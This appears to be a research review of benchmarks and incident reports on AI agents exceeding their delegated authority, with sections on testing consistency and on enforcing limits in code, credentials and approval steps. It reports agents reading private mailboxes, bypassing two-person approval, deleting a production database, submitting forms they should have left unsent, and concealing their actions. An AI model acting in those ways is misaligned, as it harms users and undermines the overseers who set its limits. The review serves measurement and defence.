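Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The runs covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, and each of these 24 configurations attempted every task once. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

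That overall figure includes 118 tasks with malicious text. To compare ordinary and malicious pressure, Zhang and colleagues used 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in which kind of trigger they contained. Agents went out of scope in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. All four models went out of scope more often under ordinary pressure, although for GLM 5.3 the difference could be due to chance.

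Training may explain this result. Companies train models to distrust commands in web pages and messages, but a vague request or an urgent bill doesn't look like an attack. The benchmark used a limited range of malicious texts, so it doesn't show that ordinary pressure is more dangerous than a skilled attacker.

Every task in the benchmark contains some kind of pressure, so Zhang and colleagues can compare different pressures but can't measure how much agents would overstep without any. A version of each task without its trigger would provide that baseline.

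### Stakes and thinking time

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when an out-of-scope action could hurt someone, though any agent that weighed the consequences of its actions should be. In 91 further pairs of tasks, the action caused direct harm, such as a loss of money or private data, in only one version of each pair. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

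Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of their authority. These pairs give the idea little support, because agents trained that way should have done noticeably better on the harmful versions, and most of the models didn't.

Overall, agents exceeded their authority at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%), but two models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, and neither change is likely to be chance. If haste were the main cause, more reasoning should have lowered both rates, but an agent can also use the extra time to find more things to do.

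### Asking the user

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They went out of scope in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

This is an association, so asking may not be what kept the agents in scope. Some tasks may make the limit easier to notice, which would lead an agent both to ask and to hold back. GLM 5.3 also overstepped more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though it consulted the user in 30% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 8.3%.

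The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison, because an agent that oversteps and then contacts the user before finishing still counts as having consulted her. The agent contacted the user in 313 out-of-scope runs, but in 214 of them it did so only after its first out-of-scope action, too late for an answer to prevent that action.

In runs where the agent asked before any out-of-scope action, the out-of-scope rate is about 5%. That figure makes asking look too effective, because an agent that oversteps on its first move cannot ask beforehand, so its run is always counted in the other group. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to a version of the harness that makes them ask before changing anything.

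The simulated user was also unusually helpful. She replied whenever the agent contacted her, knew exactly what she wanted, and refused every action on the forbidden list. A real user might answer an hour later or approve a request without reading it carefully.

### Taking more data than the task needs

Reading is the easiest way for an agent to overstep, because it changes nothing the user can see. Cao and colleagues also tested 13 models with plain tool calls on the same tasks where their planner-executor had reduced both overstepping and success. Each task had a permitted path and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. An agent that oversteps also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

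The temptation comes from the results of permitted tool calls, which include a realistic detail that makes a further step look natural but no instruction to take it. For instance, a contact record might contain a note that a fuller history exists elsewhere.

Cao and colleagues distinguish four ways agents exceed their authority: reading data beyond the permitted boundary, using a tool beyond what the task allows, pursuing more than the requested objective, and continuing after the task should have ended. Unauthorised reading was the most common for 12 of the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 45.2% of runs, while each of the other three kinds appeared in 13% to 15%.

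The benchmark contained more temptations to read data than to do anything else, but that explains only a small part of the gap. About 33% of the temptations involved data and 27% involved going beyond the objective, so the two rates would have been much closer if the agents had yielded equally often to both.

Unauthorised reading also came early, mostly between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. Agents most often expanded the objective or carried on too long between 60% and 80% of the way through, and unauthorised tool use came later still. Some of this order is unavoidable, since an agent usually gathers information before acting on it and can't carry on past the end of a job until it has nearly finished.

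Cao and colleagues think the pattern fits an agent trying to help by collecting more context, though they note that their data can't establish the cause. Their explanation is plausible because more context often does improve an answer, and a test that scores only the final email would reward the agent for searching the manager's mailbox.

A confirmation step before the email assistant sends or deletes anything would come too late to stop it from reading private folders. To prevent that, the developer has to limit what the search tool can reach from the start.

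### Do abler models overstep more?

The three benchmarks seem to give different results on how a model's ability relates to overstepping. Cao and colleagues found that models which completed more tasks also overstepped more. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Caldwell and colleagues, whose ScopeBench tasks can't be finished within the stated limits, found that models of similar ability could differ greatly in how well they stayed in scope.

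Weak models may look safe in Cao and colleagues' results because, like the planner-executor, they do little. The table gives percentages for seven of the 13 models. The last column, calculated from the published rates, covers only runs in which the model finished the task.

| Model | Finished the task | Went out of scope | Finished within scope | Out of scope among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
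| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5 | 60.5 | 37.0 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 39.9 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 44 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 | 15 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 | 7 |

Llama-4-Maverick fits the explanation well. It exceeded its authority in just 2.9% of runs, but it finished only about a quarter of the tasks, so that low rate would be of little use to a developer.

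But inactivity can't explain why Ministral-3-14B overstepped about half as often as the Qwen models in the table, because it finished 82.5% of the tasks. It also finished the largest share of tasks within scope, and a model can't raise that score by doing nothing. Even among finished runs, the models with lower completion rates overstepped less. They may have finished mainly the simpler tasks, which offered fewer opportunities to overstep, but we can't tell from the published rates.

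Task completion is also a narrow measure of ability here. Qwen3.5-4B, which has only four billion parameters, finished almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the tasks were too easy to separate the stronger models. Size didn't predict overstepping either. The largest of the five Qwen models had the lowest rate.

The way Cao and colleagues built the benchmark may have affected the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of two models used to check whether the temptations worked. Sonnet and Qwen had the highest rates of overstepping. Temptations may work especially well on the model that wrote them or on a model they have already worked on. But Llama-3.3-70B, the other model used for checking, had a low rate, so this can't fully explain the ranking.

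Zhang and colleagues found no correlation, but over a much narrower range of ability. Of their 24 configurations, 19 completed between 93% and 97% of the tasks, and the other five all used Gemini 3.8 Flash. Out-of-scope rates among those 19 still ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Among models that can do the job, then, the completion rate is almost no help in predicting whether they will respect the user's limits. The benchmark included no very weak models, so its results don't show how such models would behave.

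Across all the models in AuthorizationBench, agents went out of scope about as often in runs they didn't finish (19.7%) as in runs they finished (19.1%).

ScopeBench includes both weak and strong models, and its results help to reconcile the other two. Calculated from the published figures for its eight models, the correlation between ability and staying in scope is about −0.69, meaning that more capable models tended to stay in scope less often. Most of this apparent relationship comes from the two weakest models, and the correlation shrinks to −0.16 without them. Eight models are also too few for a firm conclusion.

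Weak models can look safer than they are if a benchmark counts only successful violations. Nemotron 3 Ultra looks about twice as safe as Claude Opus 4.8 when measured by the share of runs that reached the forbidden goal. But when the violations found by the judging model are counted, Nemotron crossed the boundary in 44 of its 180 runs and Opus in 54. Nemotron tried forbidden actions nearly as often but succeeded less often.

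The results suggest that very low ability keeps some agents from exceeding their authority, and that above that level other differences between models matter more than ability. A weak model may stay within its authority partly because it fails at its tasks, so a developer who replaces it with a better one needs to test the new model's scope separately, even if the prompt and the permissions stay the same.

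### The harness around the model

The same model can also behave differently in different harnesses. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four coding-agent harnesses, with 500 runs for each of the 20 pairs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to move an old database to a new layout. The agent opens a settings file that contains the live system's password and copies the password into a new file instead of referring to it by name. The migration works, but anyone who sees the new file can read the password.

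Agents exceeded their authority in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate was 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI and 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation between model-harness pairs to the harness, 21% to the model, and 23% to particular combinations of the two.

In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, overstepping varied more between models than between harnesses. Average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7% across its three harnesses and from 15.4% to 23.7% across its four models. The choice of harness still mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

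Part of the disagreement probably comes from how SNARE chose its scenarios. Its software kept a running estimate of how often each kind of scenario made a given pair overstep, then assigned more of that pair's runs to the kinds that did so most often. A minimum number of runs for each type of overstepping kept the coverage broad. This method finds failures efficiently, but it gave the 20 pairs different mixtures of scenarios, each weighted towards that pair's weak points. AuthorizationBench allows a cleaner comparison because every configuration faced the same 286 tasks. The two studies also used mostly different harnesses, so the harness may simply have mattered more in SNARE.

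Both studies support testing the model and harness together, because a rate measured in one harness is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another.

### Why these are not everyday rates

AuthorizationBench and SNARE both found overstepping in about one run in five, but the agreement means little because each figure depends on how hard the researchers tried to tempt the agents. All four benchmarks in this comparison set out to tempt them. The tasks in AuthorizationBench were developed from cases in which an agent had already overstepped. SNARE steered its runs towards failures and added small nudges to the prompts and files.

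Cao and colleagues ran each draft task eight times, four times with each of two models. They kept a task only if a model gave in to a planned temptation in at least two of the eight runs, and they revised or reviewed the others. A task that almost never tempted the two models was therefore unlikely to enter the benchmark. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that it doesn't estimate how common overstepping is in ordinary use. Caldwell and colleagues likewise treat ScopeBench's rates as an upper bound for work in which a permitted route exists.

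A developer would need to know how often comparable situations arise to turn such a figure into an everyday rate. If one in 50 of the email assistant's jobs contained a temptation like those in AuthorizationBench, then at a rate of 19.2% the assistant would overstep because of them in about 0.4% of all jobs. If half of all jobs did, the figure would be nearly 10%. None of the four studies measures this frequency, and it probably differs a great deal between a tidy folder and a busy inbox.

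Other features of the tests lower the measured rates. AuthorizationBench counts only the actions listed in each contract, so it misses agents that overstep in unlisted ways. Cao and colleagues' scoring has the same gap. AuthorizationBench also stopped runs after 35 turns or about five minutes, which excludes problems that develop over days.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. ScopeBench requires a code in a format that security exercises use, and Caldwell and colleagues point out that recognising the format could make an agent more cautious or lead it to believe that the rules are part of a game. They can't tell which effect is stronger.

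### Outside the tests

Reports from ordinary use show that agents exceed their authority even without an attacker, but they can't show how often. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. One is boundary violation, in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what its users understood they had delegated.

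In one of the incidents, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent had more access than the bug required because of how people had set up the job. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that the set-up determines what a user can notice, stop or undo. Their evidence comes from public reports, which often leave out details of the set-up, so it can't separate the set-up's effect from the model's.

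Some agents also hide what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its scope and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The catalogue includes only deliberate acts, so the proportion would be lower among all cases in which agents exceed their scope.

AI companies see similar behaviour in their own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged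 to United States government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to ABC News's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it was supposed to stop before submitting them.

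These two cases may have different causes. The police-site task, as ABC News describes it, invited the model to act on whatever page came up, and ABC News mentions no instruction to leave forms unsent. Someone may have failed to state a limit most people would take for granted. In the government website case, there was a limit, and the model didn't keep to it.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". That matches the results from ScopeBench, where stopping was the only correct response. It doesn't explain why agents in the other benchmarks overstepped, since they could finish the task without doing so. For example, an agent that reads a manager's mailbox to improve an email has met no obstacle. Training a model to stop when it is stuck might therefore reduce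 persistence but not this other kind of overstepping.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without web access, a model in those evaluations can't submit a form on a real site, whatever its instructions are.

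## How consistent is an agent, and how much testing shows that a restriction holds?

Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw worked on a small test inbox but later failed on her real one. A single successful trial shows that an agent can keep to a restriction, but not how often it will do so on another day, with another mailbox, or after someone rewrites the prompt. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency between identical runs and robustness to rewording as separate properties, because an agent can be consistent on one exact prompt but erratic when a user rephrases the request.

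### The same prompt, run again

Because a model picks each token partly at random, two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any point. A developer can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting for every model that allowed it, and the results still varied between runs. Servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware rounds its sums. A rounding difference occasionally changes which token is most probable, and everything after that token can then change too.

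The agents in that study tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in different orders. This matters for rules about order, such as getting approval before deleting. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do the same job in more ways.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran the same tool-calling tasks repeatedly and found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Ambiguous task descriptions made the arguments of tool calls 28% less consistent, a larger effect than the choice of model. The agents' written replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were the same, so comparing replies is a poor way to tell whether two runs took the same actions.

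### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of consistency, pass^k, comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that the software company Sierra launched in 2024. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If an agent has succeeded in c of n recorded runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4. The benchmark then averages these scores over all its tasks.

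*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking test in which the agent must find the bank's rules among roughly 700 documents. The best pass^1 was 25.5% and the best pass^4 was 13.4%. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) later reported similar results for Claude Sonnet 5 on the same tasks. Scores have risen since then. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, lists 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max on the current version of the test. That figure is an overall success rate, so it doesn't show whether consistency has improved as much.

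In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each in a simulated workplace called Thinkingbox. An attempt failed if the agent left the records wrong or made any extra change. The table gives their results with those of Tablan and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained a model for tool use. The last column shows what pass^k would be if all tasks were equally hard and all attempts independent. All results are percentages.

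| Test and model | k | One attempt | All k attempts | All k, if tasks were alike and attempts independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Banking with the right documents supplied, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 39.7 | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Retail, LOGIGEN-32B | 4 | 81.6 | 56.1 | 44.3 |
| Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 0.03 |
| Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4 | 17.6 | under 0.01 |
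| Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7 | 10.9 | under 0.01 |

Every model scored lower when it had to solve a task on every attempt, but far higher than the predictions in the last column. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half the Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 attempts, so all its failures came from the remaining tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results varied between attempts on 78.5% of them. A developer choosing between these models would learn little about this difference in consistency from their average scores.

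An agent that carries out tasks consistently may not be consistent at holding back. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on analytical tasks that they should carry out, divert or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when it should go ahead than when it should stop, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who tests a restriction with pass^k should therefore count a run as a success when the agent stays in scope.

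### The same meaning in different words

Early research suggested that rewording was a severe problem. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by as much as 76 percentage points. The effect remained in larger models and after further training on instructions. A format that worked well for one model also didn't reliably work well for another.

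Some of the variation in studies like this comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. One common automatic scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The automatic method had scored correct answers as wrong when the model would have expressed them differently.

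A stable average can still hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and that share rose to 48% on the hardest science questions. These changes largely cancel out in an average over many questions, but a user whose request is affected can get a wrong answer because of how the prompt is worded.

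Agents also lose some accuracy on τ-bench when tasks are reworded. Rigid answer matching is a less likely explanation here, because τ-bench checks the final state of a database. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task and divided the accuracy on the paraphrases by the original accuracy. On the study's dashboard, Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the eight agents ranked most robust kept between 84% and 98% of their accuracy. At 84%, an agent that solved 59% of the tasks as first written would solve about 50% after rewording. Simulated tool failures had almost no effect on most of these agents, so rewording reduced their accuracy more.

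Part of that loss may be noise. The test has only 26 tasks, and chance can lower the robustness score but can't raise it above 1. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, checked for noise by running the original prompts a second time and using the difference between the two runs as a noise floor. A change after rewording is meaningful only if it exceeds that floor. *PRISM* also tested a version with the examples removed, which raised every system's score on one measure, so cutting examples to shorten a prompt is more than a change of wording.

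In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on repeated and slightly varied questions. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related, easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but on average they answered all four questions correctly four times in a row in only 85.8% of groups. Models are probably more consistent on ordinary questions, since the researchers kept only variants that at least one of their trial models had failed. The questions involved no tools, so the result doesn't measure agents directly.

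None of these studies measures whether rewording a prohibition changes how often agents break it. The closest evidence comes from Caldwell and colleagues, who compared casual and formal scope statements and found that neither was reliably safer.

### What a clean test can rule out

Small failure rates matter more in long jobs. If an agent keeps a rule with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it keeps the rule through 100 steps is

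0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 63% of such runs would include at least one violation. The independence assumption is doing a lot of work here. The same average of 1% per step could come from one run in 50 in which the agent misunderstands the rule and breaks it at half the steps. In that case 98% of runs would be clean.

A test infers the unknown violation rate from observed runs. Suppose the email assistant completes 300 independent runs without a violation. If the true rate per run is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. For n runs without a violation, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

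In an assistant that runs every day, a 1% violation rate would make at least one violation a year almost certain. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. The calculation works only if each run is a fresh sample of the situations the assistant will meet, so repeated runs on the same few test mailboxes are not enough.

### Failures cluster in particular tasks

Cao and colleagues ran each of their tasks four times, which makes it possible to check whether violations are spread evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 57.1% of runs. If the tasks were alike and the runs independent, the share of tasks with at least one violation in four runs would be

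1 − (1 − 0.571)⁴ ≈ 0.97

The actual share was 66.2%. In tasks where Sonnet overstepped at all, it did so in about 86% of runs. The table compares Sonnet with four other models, in percentages.

| Model | Runs out of scope | Tasks with a violation: expected / actual | Runs out of scope within those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1 | 97 / 66 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5 | 98 / 73 | 83 |
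| MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.9 | 86 / 57 | 68 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 23.6 | 66 / 35 | 67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.9 | 11 / 7 | 44 |

The last column can't fall below 25%, because it includes a task only if at least one of its four runs had a violation. Even so, all five models repeated their violations in the same tasks far more than chance would explain, so something about certain tasks reliably leads an agent to commit violations. The agents weren't simply producing the same text each time, because Cao and colleagues left the usual randomness on for these runs.

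This changes how a developer should spend a testing budget. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, split the variation in agents' scores into differences between tasks and differences between runs of one task. If B is the first variance and W the second, then a test with T tasks and m runs of each has a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, of

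√(B/T + W/(T × m))

More runs per task shrink only the second term. In a rough model of Sonnet, it never oversteps in about a third of tasks and oversteps 86% of the time in the rest. This model reproduces both of Sonnet's published figures and gives B ≈ 0.166 and W ≈ 0.079. A test of 100 tasks, run once each, would then have a standard error of 5.0 points. Running each task four times would reduce it to 4.3 points, while using those 400 runs on 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5. With only the first 100 tasks, the standard error would stay above 4 points however many times they were run.

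Repeating a benchmark can make a result look more certain than it is. Sonnet's overall rate varied by only 1.1 points between the four rounds, but every round used the same 648 tasks, so this small variation doesn't show what Sonnet would do on new tasks.

Clustering is even more misleading when a test finds no violations. In the earlier experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents with stated limits broke none of them in 250 runs of five jobs. A developer who stopped there might have put the violation rate below 1.2%. In the sixth job, the same models broke the limits in 28 of 50 runs. If we count jobs instead of runs, five jobs without violations are compatible with violations in up to 45% of similar jobs.

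### Testing the email assistant

To test whether an agent follows the instruction "Do not archive, delete, move or label any message until the user has approved that change", the developer could reasonably use 300 different mailboxes, preferably copies of real ones. Some should be large enough to trigger compaction, and some should contain an urgent bill or something else that might lead the agent to act without approval. The user's requests should range from precise to vague, and a few should be impossible to complete without breaking the rule.

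The assistant goes through each mailbox twice, once with the rule in its prompt and once without it. Everything else stays the same, and each run starts from a fresh copy of the mailbox, so one run's deletions can't affect the next. The run without the rule measures the baseline directly, while against-prior accuracy only approximates it. If the assistant changes nothing in either run, that mailbox provides no evidence that the rule helps.

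A program then compares each mailbox before and after the run and searches the log for any change made before the user approved it. Unauthorised reading will show up only in the log. The assistant's own report isn't enough, because Sediqin and colleagues found confirmed cases of agents claiming success on failed tasks, and Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid calls that changed records.

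Say the assistant makes unapproved changes in 48 mailboxes without the rule and in 4 with it. The rule has then lowered the violation rate from 16% to 1.3%, though the true rate with the rule could still be about 3%. The developer should also compare each mailbox's results with and without the rule, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does with statistical tests that detect which tasks got better and which got worse. A mailbox where the assistant fails only when the rule is present may point to a confusing sentence.

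Repetition is useful at this stage because running each of the four failed mailboxes another 20 times would show whether the failure was a fluke or something in the mailbox reliably causes it. If the developer then rewrites the rule, the new version should be tested on new mailboxes, because a prompt edited until the old ones pass may work only on those. To find out whether the wording matters, the developer can run a paraphrase of the rule on the same mailboxes and rerun the original prompt to measure how much results vary by chance.

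For an action such as permanent deletion, even a large test may not be reassuring enough. After 3,000 different mailboxes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 0.1%, and an assistant that runs daily at that rate would have a 31% chance of at least one unapproved deletion within a year.

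## What can be enforced outside the prompt, and at what cost?

A developer who can't accept the remaining risk of an unapproved deletion has to put limits in the software around the model. Developers commonly leave out a tool, narrow a credential's permissions, check each call in code, require a person's approval, or make actions reversible. These measures don't depend on how the model interprets the prompt, but each covers only a small part of what the user wants, and most make the assistant slower or less useful.

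### Leaving a tool out

The bluntest way to keep an email assistant from deleting messages is to remove delete_message from its list of tools. If the model writes a call to it anyway, the harness has nothing to run. This limit is certain to hold, but the user has to delete the messages herself.

The guarantee covers only one tool, and an assistant that still has a move_message tool can put the whole inbox in the trash. A developer who cares about what happens to the mail therefore has to work out what every remaining tool could do to a message. That is very hard if the agent can run commands, because one command-line tool can do as much as hundreds of others.

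Removing a tool also can't enforce a conditional rule. An assistant needs the delete tool some of the time to follow "delete newsletters but not receipts" or "delete nothing until I agree".

### Narrowing the credential

Before an agent can access a mailbox or database, it has to present a credential, such as a password or token, to the service that holds the data. The service enforces the credential's permissions, so the same limits apply to every tool and command that uses the credential. This protection fails if the credential permits more than its owner thinks.

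That happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and fixed it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held live data and the recent backups. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April and adds that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release.

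The agent used a token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions. According to a summary on the link site bubbles.town, the company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Railway wiped the volume without asking for confirmation. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own account of what it did. The agent's reasons are therefore uncertain, but whatever they were, it could not have deleted the volume with a token that could only manage domains.

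*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) addresses this risk. Six security agencies from five countries, including the United States' NSA and CISA, produced the guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies advise giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and checking permission at every request instead of once at start-up. One of their examples of an overly broad permission is "an email assistant with write access to any inbox".

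The read-only mailbox stays read-only even after the user has approved a deletion. Temporary credentials partly solve this problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how an agent on its platform can obtain temporary credentials that are narrower than its normal permissions. An email service could similarly give the assistant a read-only credential by default, and the harness would wait for the user to approve a change before obtaining a temporary credential to make it.

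A credential can also limit what the agent reads. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises a paper by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend applying the user's access rights to every search before any result reaches the model. This would stop an office agent from searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft, since the employee it works for can't open that mailbox. It would not keep a personal assistant out of mail folders that its user wants it to avoid, because she has access to all of them.

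### Checking each call in code

A check in code can be more precise than a mailbox permission because it sees the arguments of each call. Before the harness runs delete_message on a message m, it could require that

m ∈ Approved, folder(m) = inbox, and sender(m) ∉ Protected

where Approved is the list of messages the user has agreed to delete and Protected is a list of senders whose mail must stay. The harness looks up the folder and the sender itself, so a mistaken claim by the model can't affect the result. If any condition fails, the call doesn't run.

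A check enforced outside the prompt can use only information that software can look up. For example, a user's request to "keep anything from my daughter's school" might become a rule that keeps all email from the school's domain. That rule would miss a teacher who writes from a private account, and it would keep every fundraising circular the user didn't want.

Rittenhouse and Johnson go further and recommend refusing every tool call that no rule permits. They call this the most critical design pattern for agent security and write that "the model is never the control". In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse makes the same case for narrow, temporary access and promotes several AWS security products. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice, but the government agencies recommend much the same controls. Refusing by default also blocks harmless calls. If the developer forgets to permit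 "mark as read", the assistant can't do it.

Someone also has to write these checks. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to write them for coding agents. The system reads a project's instruction file and uses the headings to work out where each rule applies, so "use pytest" under "Backend" applies only to the backend. One model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense by itself, and another turns it into a short program. Some of these programs intercept forbidden commands before they run. Others search the agent's code for banned patterns or map dependencies between parts of the project. If a rule needs judgement, a model reviews the work and warns instead of blocking.

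Sharma generated 788 checks for 12 software projects and ran them on the existing code, where they flagged 5,435 possible violations. People reviewed 384 of these and agreed with 82.8%, so about one in six was a false alarm. The review covered only flagged code, so it doesn't show how many violations the checks missed.

The main experiment gave an agent 300 programming tasks under three conditions. All three included the written rules. In two of them, the agent also received up to five rounds of feedback, either from a reviewing model or from the checks.

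| Feedback | Final work with no violations | Tasks solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| Executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the agent had up to five chances to pass the same checks that gave it feedback and scored its work. When the reviewing model examined the final work, it reported no problems in 30.1% of the work done with checks and 29.2% of the work done without feedback. Sharma suggests that the problems it reported were ones the checks don't cover. The improvement in tasks solved is better evidence because an independent set of software tests measured it. It also suggests that the checks didn't interfere with useful work.

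All the remaining violations were in the text of the code, with none in the agent's commands or the project's structure. This fits the way the system works, since it can block a forbidden command outright but only requests a correction when it finds a banned pattern in the code.

Sharma's system applies vague rules strictly. If told to "use pnpm", a program that installs software packages, it blocks three rival programs throughout the project, even if the rule's author had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that a false block is better than a missed violation because a developer can correct the rule. That is reasonable when a developer is available, but an email user whose assistant stops working may turn the check off.

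### A harness that asks

Some rules depend on what the user wants at that moment, so the harness has to ask. In a separate part of the study in which they removed scope statements from prompts, *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues compared OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, with three more permissive harnesses. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model went out of scope on the same 500 scenarios.

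| Model | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 27.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 12.8 |

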